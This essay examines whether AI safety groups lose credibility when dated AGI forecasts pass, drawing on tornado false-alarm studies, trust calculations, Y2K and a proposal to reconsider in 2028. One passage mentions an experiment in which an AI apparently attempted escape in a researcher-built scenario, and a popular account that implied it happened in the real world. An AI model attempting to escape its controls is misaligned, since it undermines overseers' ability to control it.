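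Its author first checked several published accusations and found that none cited a specific prediction that had failed. One, in Forbes, relied on calls for regulation. The author also checked three well-known warnings from 2023, none of which gave a date: the open letter asking for a six-month pause, the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and Yudkowsky's article in Time. The author then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that events had since disproved, and received none that qualified.

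The search turned up some cases that came close to being failed predictions. A 2023 report by a nonprofit, the Future Society, put models trained with as little as 10^23 computing operations in a category that could threaten humanity if seriously misaligned, and wanted developers to withdraw any they couldn't prove trustworthy. By then Meta had probably already released a model above that level, with no disaster. The search's author thought the report was mistaken but didn't count it as a failed prediction, because proposing to regulate a risk isn't the same as predicting the worst. Another reply claimed that the protest group StopAI had warned that any model above the same level could suddenly cause extinction, and later deleted the claim from its website. The search's author couldn't verify this but found it believable.

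The method had limits, most of which the author admitted. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, mostly people who already agreed with the author, and it set a high bar for examples. A listener who hears a group demand that companies delete a model will probably conclude that the group thinks the model is dangerous, and may feel misled when nothing happens, even though nobody made a prediction. One researcher who commented gave a different kind of example. He thought a popular anonymous account had described his team's experiment in a way that implied the AI had tried to escape in the real world. Others disagreed because the account had quoted the team almost word for word, leaving out only that the researchers had set up the situation. Audiences may remember alarms like these longer than they remember any predicted date.

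So before any prominent date had expired, critics had already made the accusation against organizations that had never given a date. This weakens the claim that one group's missed date will ruin the credibility of careful groups, because some critics had already stopped distinguishing between them. It also means a careful group gains less than it might hope by staying silent about dates.

The essay appeared three months before *AI 2027*, and a similar search today would find many more dates. Very few of them have passed.

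| Claim | When we can check it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 |
| *AI 2027*: superintelligence by the end of 2027, as a scenario | January 2028 |
| Marcus: no AGI in Trump's second term | January 2029 |
| Yudkowsky: an even-odds bet that AI will have killed everyone by 2030 | January 2030 |
| Hinton, in 2023: AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years | 2043 |

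Anthropic, an AI company, will probably face the first big test. It told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by early 2027. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, knew of no other AI company with an official forecast of this kind. *Situational Awareness*, a former OpenAI researcher's widely read essay series, also forecast AGI by 2027. Many of the forecasters knew one another and had read the same evidence, so if these forecasts all prove wrong within a year, they would be closer to one shared mistake, though the public may see several independent failures.

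According to the 2025 essay, the field hadn't cried wolf yet, but the accusation would be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity hadn't appeared within ten years at the most. The essay advised people who give dates to emphasize their uncertainty. A commenter who put the chance of doom from AGI at about 90% disagreed with this advice. He thought hedged language would never produce urgent political action, and that overconfidence damages a speaker's credibility only among technical people, who in his view no longer mattered most. He would accept the damage to his reputation if the world survived.

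### Evidence from weather warnings

The best research on false alarms concerns tornadoes, because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 with how often recent warnings in the same area had been false. Other things being equal, where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, apparently because people had become slower to take shelter.

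Surveys of the people who receive the warnings are less clear. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) found that residents of tornado-prone areas who thought the warnings were often wrong trusted the National Weather Service less, and that those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, found no link between a county's actual false-alarm rate and whether its residents protected themselves. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their guesses about the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate.

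If people can't tell how often the warnings on their own phones are wrong, they are unlikely to keep accurate track of who predicted what about AGI. Their trust in a safety organization may then depend less on its record than on what they have heard about it, which would make critics like Marcus more important.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested whether fewer false alarms or a stated probability would improve people's decisions. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, and paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. The experiment varied how often the advice was a false alarm. People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare, but reducing them slightly made no significant difference.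 When the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

This suggests that Kokotajlo's published probabilities would protect trust better than a year in a title, if people see them. But the participants had many nights to learn what a 30% chance means, whereas someone who hears an AGI forecast will see at most one outcome.

A missed AGI date is probably more damaging than a false tornado warning for other reasons too. Everyone knows that tornadoes exist, so a false alarm casts doubt only on the timing. No AI has ever taken over the world, so if 2027 passes without a takeover, people might conclude that it will never happen. The weather service also forecasts the weather every day, and its listeners can see that it is usually right. Safety organizations, unlike the weather service, have been accused of inventing a danger to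 attract donations, and a listener who has heard this may treat a missed date as both an error and evidence of that motive.

In another respect the comparison exaggerates the danger, because a county may get several false alarms in a year, while most safety organizations have given only one or two dates. Simmons and Sutter measured the effect of many false alarms, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of a first one.

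No published survey experiment appears to have given people different dates for AGI and measured how much they trusted the sender afterwards, or to have tested the effect of a missed date. Researchers could run one before 2028 by telling half the participants about the November 2025 delay, then asking everyone how much they trusted the AI Futures Project and a safety group that had given no date. The second question would show whether one group's missed date harms others. With about 400 people in each half, researchers could reliably detect a fall in trust from 50% to 40%.

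### Why wide forecasts rarely fail

Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of AGI covers every year of the next two decades. That may be an honest description of how little anyone knows, but it gives critics almost nothing to disprove.

Suppose a reader starts by giving a forecaster and a skeptic each a 50% chance of understanding AI better. The skeptic says there is a 3% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. The table shows how far the reader should trust the forecaster in 2029, depending on what the forecaster said and what happened.

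| Forecaster's chance of AGI by the end of 2028 | Trust if AGI hasn't arrived | Trust if it has |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 43% | 90% |
| 50% | 34% | 94% |
| 90% | 9% | 97% |

A forecaster who gave an event a 27% chance, as Kokotajlo did for AI that matches top experts, should lose very little credibility if it doesn't happen and gain a great deal if it does. So it is sometimes reasonable for people to forgive a missed date and celebrate a successful one. It is less reasonable when the audience never heard the 27%. A group can attract attention with the early year and later defend itself with its forecast's wide range, and nobody will be able to show that it said anything false.

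The project's assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development also protects its forecasts. If governments slow the companies down and 2028 arrives without AGI, the forecasts will be neither right nor wrong. The forecasters stated this condition openly and had a good reason for it, since they can't predict politics. But they also campaign for governments to slow the companies down, and if they succeed, we may never know whether their dates were accurate.

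Something similar happened with the Y2K bug. Programmers spent more than a decade correcting software that stored years as two digits, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people decided the danger had been imaginary. The 2025 essay discusses Y2K to answer critics who call it an earlier false alarm. Y2K should also worry safety organizations, because a warning that works can look the same as one that was wrong. An organization that helps prevent a catastrophe can't count on getting credit for it, and an organization that exaggerated the danger could claim afterwards that its warnings had worked.

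Short-term predictions like the scenario's are the best answer to these problems, but most safety organizations publish nothing that readers can check in the same way. Even the AI Futures Project's newer forecasts are harder to check than the scenario on one point, since the Irish Examiner and eWeek both noticed that the forecasts no longer include an estimate of when AI might destroy humanity.

### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

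The LessWrong post that urged readers to consider chilling out in 2028 suggested that if 2028 feels basically like 2025, the whole community should stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. The writer didn't ask anyone to change course immediately. He expected people in 2028 to say that timelines had turned out to be a little longer than they had thought, but that AGI was just around the corner. He compared this to an auditory illusion in which a tone seems to rise forever without getting any higher.

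It is sensible to ask people to agree on a test before they know the result. A director is more likely to admit in advance that three quiet years would change her mind than afterwards, when her staff, donors and career depend on the answer.

But the writer said he couldn't define "basically like it does today" precisely. AI improved a great deal between 2025 and late 2026, as even the project's critics would mostly accept, so 2028 is unlikely to feel like 2025. Under this test, then, no one might have to reconsider, even if AGI remained decades away. A better test would name a milestone. Kokotajlo's April forecast gave even odds of an Automated Coder by mid-2028. If no company is close to having one by the end of 2029, someone who relied on his forecast should expect AGI considerably later than she did in 2026.

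Each organization would also need to decide what it would do differently. PauseAI US might change nothing, because its case for a pause doesn't depend on a date. A program that trains people for urgent work might lengthen its courses and encourage more of its fellows to do doctorates. No safety organization appears to have published a rule of this kind, and the first to do so would give its critics a date on which to hold it to account.
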